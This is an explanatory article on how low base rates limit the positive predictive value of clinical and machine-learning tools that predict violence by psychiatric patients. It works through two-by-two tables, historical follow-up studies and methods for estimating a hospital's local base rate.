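# Base rates and positive predictive value in machine learning prediction of violence by psychiatric patients

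## Violence prediction in psychiatry and the measures used to judge it

Violence prediction in psychiatry means estimating how likely a patient is to attack someone within a stated time, such as the next week on a ward or the first year after leaving hospital. Clinicians have long done this by judgement, and now also have checklists and statistical scores. Researchers train machine learning models on health records for the same purpose. Prediction is difficult with all of these methods because most patients are not violent. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, put the share who are violent at under 10% among people with schizophrenia-spectrum or personality disorders, and under 5% among people with other disorders. This share is called the base rate, meaning the proportion of a defined group of patients who have the outcome within a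 stated time. When the base rate is low, a method that is good at identifying violent patients can still flag many more who would not have attacked anyone.

Suppose a man is admitted to an acute ward, and the hospital's software flags him as at high risk of violence. The nurse in charge needs to know how likely the flag is to be right before she decides whether to put him under continuous observation, ask for a bed on a more secure unit, or carry on as usual. The vendor has told the hospital that the software flags 70% of the patients who become violent and 20% of those who do not. The chance that a flag is right also depends on how many patients on such wards become violent. If 5% do, that chance is about 16%, so roughly five flags in six are false alarms.

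### Who predicts, and with what

Smaller decisions, such as whether to observe a patient on a ward, depend on predictions of violence, and so do larger ones. In *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, Henry Steadman listed the larger ones as admission, placement within or between institutions, and discharge, under civil or criminal orders. Community teams also make predictions when they decide whom to visit first. By law, a judge usually makes the final decision on detention, but the psychiatrist's opinion can determine the outcome in practice. In *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, a 1973 meeting paper, Steadman reported that New York courts agreed with the psychiatric recommendation in about 90% of the criminal competency cases he was then studying.

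The oldest method is unaided clinical judgement. A clinician interviews the patient, reads the notes, perhaps discusses the case with colleagues, and forms a view. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) called this the clinical method and contrasted it with the mechanical method, in which a formal procedure such as an equation turns the data into a prediction.

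Actuarial scores are mechanical in this sense, because the assessor fills in fixed items, such as age and past violence, and a formula combines them. Two examples are the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) and the Classification of Violence Risk (COVR). The COVR is software that uses a classification tree, in which the answer to one question determines the next. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) reported that actuarial methods had outperformed clinical ones in studies from 1970 to 2000. Buchanan also pointed out that past violence and a few sociodemographic facts predict most of the violent acts that longer instruments can predict. Because they rely on past violence, actuarial scores will miss most patients who become violent for the first time.

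Structured professional judgement sits between the two. The assessor works through a fixed list of risk factors and, as *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* explains, may rate each one 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present. The assessor then weighs the ratings without a formula and decides whether the patient is at low, moderate or high risk. The developers of the best-known such instrument, the HCR-20, wrote that "it makes little sense to sum the number of risk factors", since a single factor can be enough to rate someone high-risk.

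Machine learning is a form of mechanical prediction in which an algorithm works out the rule from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of "black box" models, whose workings a person cannot readily follow. Twelve used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Nine used gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Another nine used neural networks, and five applied language processing to police reports or medical records. For a hospital considering buying such a model, it matters that 26 of the studies concerned criminal violence and only eight concerned violence by inpatients.

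A category such as "high risk" is useful only if the people placed in it become violent at a fairly steady rate. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* raises the possibility that they do not, because the rate among high-risk cases should rise and fall with the rate in the whole population. If so, nobody can reliably estimate an individual patient's probability of violence without knowing the local base rate. This applies to a psychiatrist's opinion as much as to a neural network, and both can be checked with the same table.

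### Reading one table

Take 1,000 imaginary patients on wards like the nurse's, run the software on all of them, and wait to see who becomes violent.

| | Became violent | Did not become violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 (true positives) | 190 (false positives) | 225 |
| Not flagged | 15 (false negatives) | 760 (true negatives) | 775 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The other basic measures are also simple fractions:

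- Sensitivity, which machine learning papers call recall, is the share of patients who become violent whom the tool flags: 35 of 50, or 70%.
- Specificity is the share of patients who do not become violent whom the tool leaves unflagged: 760 of 950, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is one minus specificity, the share of non-violent patients whom the tool flags: 190 of 950, or 20%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged patients who become violent: 35 of 225, or 15.6%.
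- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not become violent: 760 of 775, or 98.1%.

Sensitivity, specificity and the false positive rate are calculated from the columns of the table. They start from the outcome, which nobody knows when the decision has to be made. PPV and NPV are calculated from the rows and start from whether the patient was flagged, which the nurse does know. Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, makes the same distinction and argues that measures that start from the outcome have little direct relevance to clinical decisions.

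The most common mistake in this field is to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Both are calculated from the same 190 wrongly flagged patients. Dividing by the 950 patients who were not violent gives the false positive rate, 20%. Dividing by the 225 patients who were flagged gives the share of flags that are wrong, 84%. A manager who hears "a 20% false positive rate" may well conclude that four flags in five are right, when fewer than one in six are. The older literature does not use the term reliably. Steadman reported a "false positive rate" of nearly two to one for a group of Massachusetts patients judged dangerous, of whom 34.7% committed further violent offences. That figure is the ratio of wrong flags to right ones, which differs from both measures above.

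A flag with a PPV of 15.6% is still informative, because flagged patients are about three times as likely to become violent as the average patient on the ward and eight times as likely as unflagged ones. The NPV of 98.1% is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of all the patients were non-violent and the unflagged group still contains 15 of the 50 who became violent.

Two further measures come from the same cells. The number needed to detain is one divided by the PPV, or 6.4 here, so the hospital would have to hold six or seven flagged patients to include one who would have been violent. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, 70% over 20%, or 3.5. Multiplying the odds of violence before a flag (50 to 950) by this ratio gives the odds after it (35 to 190). The likelihood ratio and the base rate together therefore determine the PPV.

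### Scores, thresholds, AUC and calibration

Most models produce a risk score, such as a probability of 0.12, and somebody chooses a threshold at or above which the software flags the patient. A lower threshold flags more of the violent patients but also more of the others, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Each threshold has its own two-by-two table, so a sensitivity quoted without its threshold means very little. Even at a fixed threshold, sensitivity and specificity may differ between populations. Singh warns that sensitivity tends to rise and specificity to fall as the base rate goes up, contrary to the popular belief that both are intrinsic properties of an instrument.

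To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen violent patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violent one. It ranges from 0.5 for chance ranking to 1 for perfect ranking.

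The AUC can be calculated from the table if the tool's only scores are flagged and not flagged. Fifty violent and 950 non-violent patients make 47,500 possible pairs. Only the violent patient is flagged in 26,600 pairs, and only the non-violent patient is flagged in 2,850. The remaining 18,050 are ties and count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.75, which many readers would consider respectable, even though 84% of the tool's flags are wrong. In a setting with ten times as many non-violent patients and the same share of them flagged, the AUC would still be 0.75, but the PPV would drop below 2%.

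The AUC also ignores whether the predicted risks are true as numbers. That is the business of calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates of violence then observed. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 15%, about 15 of them should become violent. Halve every prediction and the ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUC does too, but a clinician who takes the numbers at face value will now underestimate every patient. Of the 38 machine learning studies that Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed, 29 reported an AUC and only eight reported calibration. (Singh counts PPV and NPV as calibration measures as well, which can mislead. The PPV in the table is 15.6% whether the software displayed a risk of 16% or of 60% beside each flagged name.)

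### How the problem came to light

Psychologists knew about this difficulty long before software was used to predict violence. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (a cutting score is a threshold), argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone. The nurse's software fails that standard. It classifies 795 of the 1,000 patients correctly, while a rule of flagging nobody would classify 950 correctly. The standard is too blunt for violence, because it treats a missed assault and an unnecessary flag as equally bad, but it does show that "80% accurate" is a weak selling point. Meehl and Rosen complained that publications on tests "virtually never" gave base rates, so readers could not make the comparison. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit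 Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed that colleagues tended to treat a sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. On the ward, that mistake would mean believing that a flagged patient has a 70% chance of becoming violent, when the chance is 16%.

Meehl later helped apply the argument to law. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) asked what could justify confining people in hospital who had committed no crime. They supposed that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that a test separates killers from non-killers with 95% effectiveness. Among 100,000 people, the test would identify 95 of the 100 killers but also wrongly flag 4,995 of the 99,900 others, giving a PPV of just under 2%. They wrote that 54 harmless people would be confined for each dangerous one, but 4,995 divided by 95 is about 53. Their figure is closer to the total number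 of people confined per killer identified.

These figures are invented, and killing is an extreme outcome to predict. Livermore and colleagues also considered a less extreme case, in which paranoid patients kill at five times the ordinary rate, and the same test still isolated ten harmless people for every dangerous one. They did not think a psychiatrist's personal assessment would solve this problem either. Of about 60 studies they knew of, only one showed clinical judgement clearly beating statistical prediction.

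Livermore and colleagues' moral argument does not depend on the invented numbers. They wrote that sociological data could already identify groups in which 50 to 80% of people would go on to criminal or delinquent conduct, and that society left those people free until they acted. Commitment might be defended on the grounds that mentally ill people are less responsible for what they do, or that treatment can help them. Livermore and colleagues replied that mental illness is not the same as lack of criminal responsibility, and that they saw no reason to think dangerous people who were mentally well would be less treatable.

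By then a court ruling had already led to a test on real patients. Johnnie Baxstrom had finished a prison sentence for assault in New York in 1961, but the state kept him in a prison hospital because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for a civil one. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966) the US Supreme Court held that this denied him equal protection of the law. New York then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary civil hospitals. The transfer mattered for research because detention normally hides false positives. Researchers can't observe whether a patient would have harmed anyone if he had not been detained.

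Steadman's team followed all 47 women and a random sample of 199 of the 920 men. Over four years, 20% had a record of assault, in hospital or outside. About half of the patients went home at some point. Of the 121 in the sample who did, police arrested 21 and courts convicted nine, mostly of misdemeanours. Only 26 of the full 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane (Steadman's later chapter gives 24).

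Treated as a flag for violence, the psychiatrists' judgement had a PPV of about 20% for any recorded assault. That figure may not apply to other psychiatric patients. These patients were 47 years old on average and had spent 14 years in such institutions, and half were still in hospital, under supervision, when the follow-up ended. Steadman said that they did not resemble new admissions. The judgement may still have partly distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Among 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two preceding years, only 6% had a recorded assault, though that group was about ten years older, and age could account for much of the difference.

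In the study, Steadman scored each patient's criminal history from 0 to 15. The men averaged 6.0 and the patients who had to go back averaged 9.2, a statistically significant difference. Yet over 90% of the patients who scored 9 or more did not go back, because the base rate was low. Cocozza and Steadman later reanalysed the data and found two factors that, especially in combination, were strongly related to later arrest and dangerous behaviour. PPV can be low despite such a strong relationship when few patients have the outcome.

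Cocozza and Steadman also tested unaided judgement more directly, using New York defendants unfit to stand trial whom court psychiatrists had classed as dangerous or not. Among those later released, police arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants (14%) for a violent crime within the three-year follow-up, and 11 of the 70 others (16%). Sensitivity was 54% and the false positive rate 58%, so the label did no better than chance. Arrests miss a good deal of violence and the groups were small, but the two groups did not differ significantly in recorded assaults in hospital either.

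Results like these persuaded many people that psychiatrists could not predict violence at all. In 2008 Buchanan wrote that this view was no longer tenable, because a range of methods, including clinical ones, consistently did better than chance. But he concluded that, at the rates of violence usual among outpatients, a hospital that detained everyone its method flagged would detain many people for each violent act it prevented, and that even a substantially better method was unlikely to change this.

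## Finding the base rate for the patients, the outcome and the time window

Published rates of violence by psychiatric patients range from about one patient in five to fewer than one in 100,000. Most of that spread comes from researchers' choices about which patients to follow, what to count as violence, and how long to follow the patients. Kozhevnikova and colleagues give broad figures by diagnosis but don't specify the act or the period, so those figures can't be used to calculate a PPV. The nurse needs the rate at which patients on wards like hers commit the act that the software predicts, within the period it predicts for.

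### Rates from common to very rare

Acute wards have some of the highest rates. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Violence by Psychiatric Acute Inpatients* (Iozzino, Ferrari and colleagues, 2015) pooled 35 studies of 23,972 inpatients in high-income countries. In the pooled estimate, 17% of patients (95% confidence interval 14% to 20%) physically harmed someone, or tried to, at least once during their stay. Rates in single studies ranged from 3% to 44%. *An analysis of Chinese nursing electronic medical records to predict violence* (Hu, Hung and colleagues, 2023) found violence in 406 of 2,064 admissions (19.7%) to a Taiwanese hospital. But it also counted threats to hit someone and damage to property, so the similarity between the two rates is partly a coincidence.

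The best English figure for patients in the community comes from services for people with a possible first episode of psychosis. In *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023) followed 1,145 people assessed by two such services. Within 12 months, 131 of them (11%) had a police record for a violent offence or an entry in their health records describing violence that involved a weapon or an injury.

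Convictions are much rarer. *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) used national registers to follow 75,158 Swedish patients with schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder, starting from one randomly chosen contact with services for each. Over the next 12 months, 869 of 37,221 men (2.3%) and 181 of 37,937 women (0.5%) committed a violent crime that led to a conviction. The definition of violent crime was broad, ranging from homicide to indecent exposure and illegal threats. Swedish courts convict people regardless of mental disorder, so cases were not excluded because of illness.

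The main British source for homicide is the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide, Homicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH). According to its *Annual report 2026*, an estimated 622 people convicted of homicide in England, Wales and Scotland from 2013 to 2023 had been in contact with mental health services in the previous 12 months. They averaged 57 a year and made up 11% of all homicide convictions.

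Calculating a base rate also requires the number of patients, which can be estimated from the Inquiry's suicide figures. England had 1,337 patient suicides in 2023, at a rate of 35.5 per 100,000 service users, which makes about 3.8 million service users. England had 509 of the homicide convictions over the 11 years, or 46 a year. Dividing the yearly convictions by the number of patients gives about 1.2 per 100,000 patients a year, or one in 81,000. This rate is approximate because it uses the 2023 number of patients for the whole period.

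The number of homicides depends on which cases are counted. *Mentally Disordered Offenders* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) gives a health minister's May 2026 estimates of 54, 56 and 58 convicted patients for 2021, 2022 and 2023. The minister warned that delayed trials would probably add more. *HUNDREDS KILLED BY NHS MENTAL HEALTH PATIENTS* (Hagger, 2025) reports that the charity Hundred Families counted at least 392 patients in England from 2018 to 2023, a higher figure of about 65 a year that includes people who were only suspected of a killing. The charity's *Patient Homicides in England* gives totals for individual NHS trusts that range from 2 to 43. Using the charity's figure of 65 a year would raise the rate to about 1.7 per 100,000, which makes no practical difference for predicting homicide.

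Killings of strangers are rarer still, and the published figures are easy to misread. Räsänen, Ojansuu and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of stranger homicides by psychotic individuals*, pooled 13 studies and found that 12.7% of homicide offenders with psychosis had killed a stranger. An earlier meta-analysis by Nielssen, Large and colleagues had put it at 9%. Both are shares of people who have already killed, so neither is a base rate for patients. (Studies also disagree about who is a stranger. Some include acquaintances, and others only people the killer had never met.)

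Nielssen and colleagues also estimated the risk at about one stranger homicide per 14 million people a year, a figure the National Elf Service quotes. The Finnish figure that Räsänen and colleagues cite is 0.022 per 100,000 person-years, or one per 4.5 million people. Both rates are for the whole population, which suits a member of the public wondering about the danger, but the base rate for a classifier is the rate among patients. If between 2.6% and 4.2% of people have a psychotic disorder at some time in their lives, as Räsänen and colleagues report, the Finnish rate becomes roughly one in 120,000 to 190,000 such people a year, and the Nielssen estimate becomes roughly one in 360,000 to 590,000.

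| Patients | Outcome | Period | Rate | One patient in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions to a Taiwanese hospital's acute wards | Attack, threat to hit or property damage | One stay | 19.7% | 5 | Hu and colleagues |
| Acute inpatients, high-income countries | Physical harm or attempted harm | One stay | 17% | 6 | Iozzino and colleagues |
| People assessed for early psychosis, England | Violent offence in police records, or weapon or injury in health records | 12 months | 11% | 9 | Whiting and colleagues |
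| Swedish men with schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder | Conviction for violent crime | 12 months | 2.3% | 43 | Fazel and colleagues |
| Swedish women with the same disorders | Conviction for violent crime | 12 months | 0.5% | 210 | Fazel and colleagues |
| Mental health service users, England | Conviction for homicide | One year | 1.2 per 100,000 | 81,000 | Calculated from NCISH |
| People with a lifetime psychotic disorder, Finland | Killing a stranger | One year | 0.5 to 0.8 per 100,000 | 120,000 to 190,000 | Calculated from Räsänen and colleagues |

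### Which patients

The 17% for acute wards is an average across very different places. A study of 79 Australian patients found 44%, while an Italian study of 2,395 found 3%. Chance explained almost none of the variation between studies. Iozzino and colleagues found higher rates in studies with more men, more involuntary patients, more patients with schizophrenia and more with alcohol problems. When results differ this much, their pooling method also gives a small study nearly as much weight as a large one. If every patient counts equally, the rate across their 35 studies is 12% (2,895 violent patients out of 23,972). A hospital that uses the 17% as its own base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

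The rate of violence can vary widely by diagnosis within one hospital group. Eisele, Flammer and Steinert (2021), in *Incidents of aggression in German psychiatric hospitals*, examined 64,367 cases treated in ten hospitals in 2019. Staff had recorded aggression towards other people or objects in 7.9% of them. Outside forensic care, the rate was 26% for organic disorders such as dementia, 15% for schizophrenic disorders and about 3% for both addiction and mood disorders. In forensic psychiatry, where patients stay for about five years, the rate was 20.5%. A hospital-wide rate would therefore be far too low for a dementia ward and too high for a detoxification ward.

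The base rate also depends on when patients enter the count. In the English early psychosis services, 10% of the 845 people offered follow-up after assessment were violent within the year, compared with 15% of the 300 who were not taken on. A service that calculated its base rate from its own caseload would therefore underestimate the rate for a tool intended for the first assessment.

### What counts as violence, and who writes it down

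In *Hostility and violence of acute psychiatric inpatients*, Raja and Azzoni (2005) recorded hostility without violence in 40.9% of admissions to an Italian psychiatric intensive care unit, and violence in 3.0%. Counting both would raise the base rate from 3% to 44%. Hu and colleagues list recent inpatient studies whose rates differ just as much. A Swiss study that required violent physical contact found 4.4%, and a Dutch study that also counted verbal aggression, damage to objects and self-harm found 63.5%. Before using a vendor's base rate, it is worth checking which outcomes it counts.

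A study from the Berlin prison hospital shows how much the definition of violence can change a tool's apparent performance. In *Identifying Violent Behavior Using the Oxford Mental Illness and Violence Tool*, Negatsch, Voulgaris and colleagues (2019) looked back at 474 male patients with schizophrenia spectrum or bipolar disorder. They classed a patient as violent if physical aggression, verbal aggression or damage to property had led staff to put him under special observation. By that definition, 191 (40%) were violent. They tested the tool that Fazel and colleagues had built from the Swedish data, using the same 5% threshold. Its PPV was 72% in Berlin, against 11% in Sweden, even though its sensitivity and specificity were both lower in Berlin. The PPV was higher because the tool was predicting a much more common outcome in a much more troubled group of patients.

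Another weakness of the Berlin outcome is that it depends on a decision by staff. If a hospital used flags to decide whom to observe, and then counted observation as evidence of violence, the flags would cause the outcome they were meant to predict.

Even with the same definition of violence, the base rate depends on the source of the data. Of the 131 violent people in the English early psychosis study, 55 appeared only in police data, 33 only in health records and 43 in both. With police data alone, Whiting and colleagues would have found 98 people (8.6%), and with health records alone 76 (6.6%). Police may never hear about an assault on a ward, and a mental health team may lose touch with a patient who goes to prison.

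Some violent people were probably missing from both the health records and the police data. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many. Of the 76 people in the health records, 43 (57%) were also in the police data. If the 98 people in the police data were likewise 57% of everyone who was violent, the total would be about 173, or 15% of the cohort. The method assumes that appearing in one source doesn't change a person's chance of appearing in the other. That is doubtful because nurses sometimes call the police and sometimes decide not to, so the 15% is only a rough indication of how much both sources may miss.

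Convictions leave out still more, because somebody has to report the act, the police have to identify the person, and a court has to convict. This partly explains why the Swedish rate, 1.4% for men and women together, is so far below the English rate of 11%. The Swedish patients were also older, with an average age of about 44, compared with 25 in England. Before Whiting and colleagues adjusted the Swedish tool to the English rate, it predicted fewer than a fifth of the violent cases that occurred. Asking patients can reveal acts that no official recorded, such as hitting a relative at home, though patients may forget or conceal things. Rates based on self-report and rates based on convictions are not interchangeable.

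Ward logs also miss incidents. In *Frequency and severity of aggressive incidents in acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland* (2007), Abderhalden, Needham and colleagues checked for unrecorded incidents by reading shift reports that covered 573 treatment days. They found 11 incidents for which nobody had filled in a form. None was severe, and seven were verbal outbursts that the form's definition did not clearly cover. At the study's average rate, staff would have filled in about ten forms over that many days, so the other four mean that they missed roughly a quarter of the incidents they should have recorded. Other hospitals may miss a much larger share. Abderhalden and colleagues cite a 1981 American estimate that there were five times as many assaults as staff had formally reported.

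Recording habits also change over time. In the German hospitals, staff were reluctant to fill in the forms until their representatives realised that the figures documented how dangerous the work was. The hospital that had introduced the forms most recently, in 2018, reported aggression in 4.2% of cases. The one that had used them since 2006 reported 9.4%. Eisele and colleagues put the low figure down to under-reporting. A hospital that buys prediction software and a new incident form in the same year should expect its base rate to rise even if nobody behaves any differently. (Who gets recorded as violent may also be biased, which matters for fairness as well as for the rate.)

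Some high figures in the literature are the share of staff who have experienced aggression, not the share of patients who have been aggressive. The review *Aggression on the psychiatric ward* found studies in which 65% to 99% of staff had experienced it. One patient can be aggressive to a whole team, and staff may be reporting on their entire career.

### Stays, days and repeat incidents

Hospitals often report incidents per 100 patient-days, whereas a classifier flags patients. To convert one into the other, a hospital needs the average length of stay and the average number of incidents per violent patient:

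share of stays with an incident = (incidents per day × days per stay) ÷ incidents per stay that had any

For example, the German data recorded 17,599 incidents in 64,367 cases, or 0.273 per case. Cases with any aggression had 3.46 incidents on average, and dividing 0.273 by 3.46 gives the share of cases with any aggression, 7.9%.

Leaving out that division greatly overestimates the share of patients who are aggressive. The Swiss wards recorded 760 incidents in 41,560 treatment days, or 1.83 per 100 days. With an average stay of 17.7 days, that makes 0.32 incidents per stay. The recorded share of aggressive patients was 13%, but a manager might conclude from the 0.32 that it was about a third. The standard formula for random events, which assumes that incidents fall on patients purely by chance, gives a share of 1 − e^(−0.32), or 28%, still more than double the recorded figure.

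Both calculations fail because a small share of patients account for many of the incidents. In the Swiss study, 38 patients (1.9%) accounted for half of all incidents. In *Consistency of Violence*, McIvor, Payne-Gill and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in South London, where 104 of 2,524 inpatients (4%) accounted for half of the violence and aggression in 2020. One patient had 49 recorded incidents. A hospital could not have identified all 104 from its earlier records, because 47 of them had no recorded incident before 2020.

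The South London figures also show the effect of a longer period. Staff logged 2,258 incidents, and patients spent an average of 44.6 days in hospital during the year, which works out at 2.0 incidents per 100 days, close to the Swiss rate. Yet 27% of the South London patients had an incident, twice the Swiss share. The London count covered all of a patient's time in hospital in a calendar year, over two admissions on average. The incident categories differed, and London staff used their own judgement about what to log, but the time at risk must explain a good part of the gap.

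A hospital also can't scale a rate in proportion to time. On the Swiss wards, 18% of physical attacks happened on the day of admission and 46% within the first week, while 13% came after three months. If the software produces its score on the second day, attacks on the first day don't belong in its base rate. Fazel and colleagues put the risk of a violent crime at around 5% to 10% in the five years after diagnosis, which would be misleading as a base rate for a 12-month prediction. The models that Kozhevnikova and colleagues reviewed covered 45 weeks on average for inpatient violence and five years for general criminal violence, so such mismatches are easy to make.

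### Estimating a local rate

A hospital can estimate its own base rate from past records before it signs a contract. The steps are simple, but the second and third take time.

1. Write the prediction down as a question with nothing left open, such as "Of patients admitted to these two wards, what share will physically attack someone between the second day and the end of the seventh?" Start the clock when the software would produce its score.
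2. List every patient who met that description in a past period, including those who left early or moved elsewhere. Choose a period old enough for the records to be complete, which for convictions may mean several years. Decide how to treat repeat admissions and deaths. In the sample that Fazel and colleagues used to build their tool, 1,702 patients died within the year and only 830 committed a violent offence.
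3. Search at least two sources for the outcome. The people who judge the entries should not know the software's scores. Read the shift notes for a random sample of days to see how much the incident log leaves out.
4. Count the patients with at least one event, divide by all the patients on the list, and calculate a 95% confidence interval.
5. Repeat the calculation with an allowance for missed cases, and again each year or whenever the recording form changes.

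For the interval, the Wilson method works well with low rates, and Whiting and colleagues used it for their 11%. If p is the observed share, n the number of patients and z is 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a hospital finds that 30 of 600 admitted patients were violent, a rate of 5%. The 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 7.0%. If 3 of 60 were violent, the rate would still be 5%, but the interval would be 1.7% to 13.7%, which is too wide to be of much use. The hospital would need about 1,800 patients to estimate a 5% rate to within one percentage point either way.

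The interval accounts for chance but not for violent patients missing from the log. If the log had missed one violent patient in four, the true count would be 40 of 600, or 6.7%, with an interval from 4.9% to 9.0%. A cautious hospital would therefore use a range of about 3.5% to 9% and calculate the PPV at both ends.

Existing care also affects the base rate. Nurses already watch, medicate or move the patients who worry them, and some of those patients would otherwise have attacked someone. The recorded rate therefore reflects current practice, and a ward that changes its practice will need a new estimate.

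A trust can't estimate a base rate for homicide from its own records. At the national rate, a trust with 20,000 patients would expect about one conviction every four years, so most years would have none. When the count is zero, the upper 95% limit is roughly three divided by the number of patients, which here is 15 per 100,000, or about 12 times the national rate. The trust therefore can't determine whether its patients are safer or more dangerous than average, and has to use the national rate.

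## Calculating the positive predictive value from the base rate

To work out how often a flag will be right, a hospital needs the base rate, the tool's sensitivity and its false positive rate. The hospital can do the calculation on paper in a minute, before its first meeting with a vendor.

### From a head count to a formula

In a group of 10,000 patients with a base rate of 5%, 500 become violent and 9,500 do not. A tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 400 of the 500 and 1,900 (20%) of the 9,500. Of the 2,300 flagged patients, 400 become violent, so the PPV is 17.4%.

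Replacing the head counts with shares gives the general formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all patients whom the tool flags correctly, here 4%. The denominator is the share whom it flags, correctly or not, which is 4% plus 19%. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to the tool's flags. The table repeats the calculation for the same tool at other base rates.

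| Base rate | Violent patients flagged, per 10,000 | Non-violent patients flagged, per 10,000 | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% |
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

From the top row to the bottom, correct flags fall from 1,600 to 8, while wrong flags rise only from 1,600 to 1,998. The model produces about as many false alarms on a ward where violence is rare as on one where it is common, but far fewer of the patients it flags are actually violent.

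### The same calculation in odds

Odds make the arithmetic easier. At a base rate of 5%, there is one violent patient for every 19 non-violent ones, so the odds are 1 to 19. The tool flags 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, which makes the ratio between them four times larger among flagged patients. The four is the positive likelihood ratio, 80% divided by 20%:

odds after a flag = odds before × positive likelihood ratio

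The odds after a flag are therefore 4 to 19. Four patients in every 23 are violent, which is 17.4% again.

Multiplying the base rate by the likelihood ratio gives a quick estimate of the PPV, which is useful for checking a sales claim in one's head. For any tool that does better than chance, the true PPV is never higher than this estimate, and for rare outcomes the two are almost equal. With a base rate of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 4, the estimate is 4% and the true PPV is 3.9%. About one in 81,000 patients is convicted of homicide each year, so if a tool with the same likelihood ratio predicted these convictions, about one flag in 20,000 would be right.

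The odds also help to explain the psychologist John Monahan's 1981 conclusion that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one in three predictions of violence. A US Supreme Court justice later relied on that conclusion in a dissent. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, went back to the studies behind it. One was the Massachusetts follow-up, in which about 35% of the 49 patients judged dangerous were later violent. The same clinicians had judged another 386 patients safe, and they were right about 92% of those. Only 11% of all 435 patients became violent.

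Those percentages imply about 17 correct flags, 32 wrong ones and 31 missed patients. Sensitivity was therefore about 35%, the false positive rate 8% and the likelihood ratio a little over 4. The clinicians did respectably, since the patients they flagged had about four times the overall odds of violence. But they were wrong about roughly two-thirds of those patients, because the overall odds were only about one to eight.

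### Working backwards from a target

A hospital may prefer to decide first how often a flag must be right, and then ask what sort of tool could manage it. The formula turns round easily:

likelihood ratio needed = target odds ÷ odds before a flag

| Base rate | Ratio needed for a PPV of 25% | For a PPV of 50% | For a PPV of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 4 | 12 |
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
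| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |
| 0.1% | 333 | 999 | 2,997 |

For half of all flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio must be 99. If the tool has a sensitivity of 62%, its false positive rate can be no higher than 62% divided by 99, or 0.63%, so its specificity must be about 99.4%. Among 10,000 patients, the tool finds 62 of the 100 who are violent and can wrongly flag at most 62 of the other 9,900. Even a tool that found all 100 would need a specificity of about 99%.

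The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found pooled likelihood ratios of roughly 6 to 10. A ratio of 99 would be about ten times the highest of these. Suicide is also a rare outcome, and at a base rate of 2%, the pooled ratios give a PPV of 11% to 17%. Half the flags would be correct only if the ratio were about 50. The comparison with violence is only a rough one, because the outcome and the tools are different.

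Readers can also use the formula to find the base rate behind an advertised PPV, since the odds of violence before a flag equal the odds after it divided by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a brochure gives 80% sensitivity, 80% specificity and a PPV of 50%. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds after a flag are 1 to 1, so the odds before it were 1 to 4, and 20% of the patients in the vendor's test were violent. A hospital with a base rate of 5% should expect a PPV of 17% from the same product.

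### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

At a base rate of 1%, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a PPV of 3.9%. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the PPV to 4.8%. Keeping sensitivity at 80% and raising specificity to 90% would increase it to 7.5%, and raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 45%.

The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Sensitivity can't go above 100%, so a tool that starts at 80% can raise its ratio by a quarter at most, from 4 to 5 if its false positive rate is 20%. Each halving of the false positive rate doubles the ratio.

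Mossman's example is an airport metal detector that sounds for 99.9% of armed passengers and 10% of unarmed ones. If one passenger in 1,000 carries a weapon, a million passengers set off 999 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones, so 99% of alarms are false. (Mossman mistakenly prints 99,999 false alarms.) Technicians then adjust the detector to catch almost every armed passenger, which lowers its specificity from 90% to 80%. It now catches one more armed passenger per million screened and produces another 99,900 false alarms.

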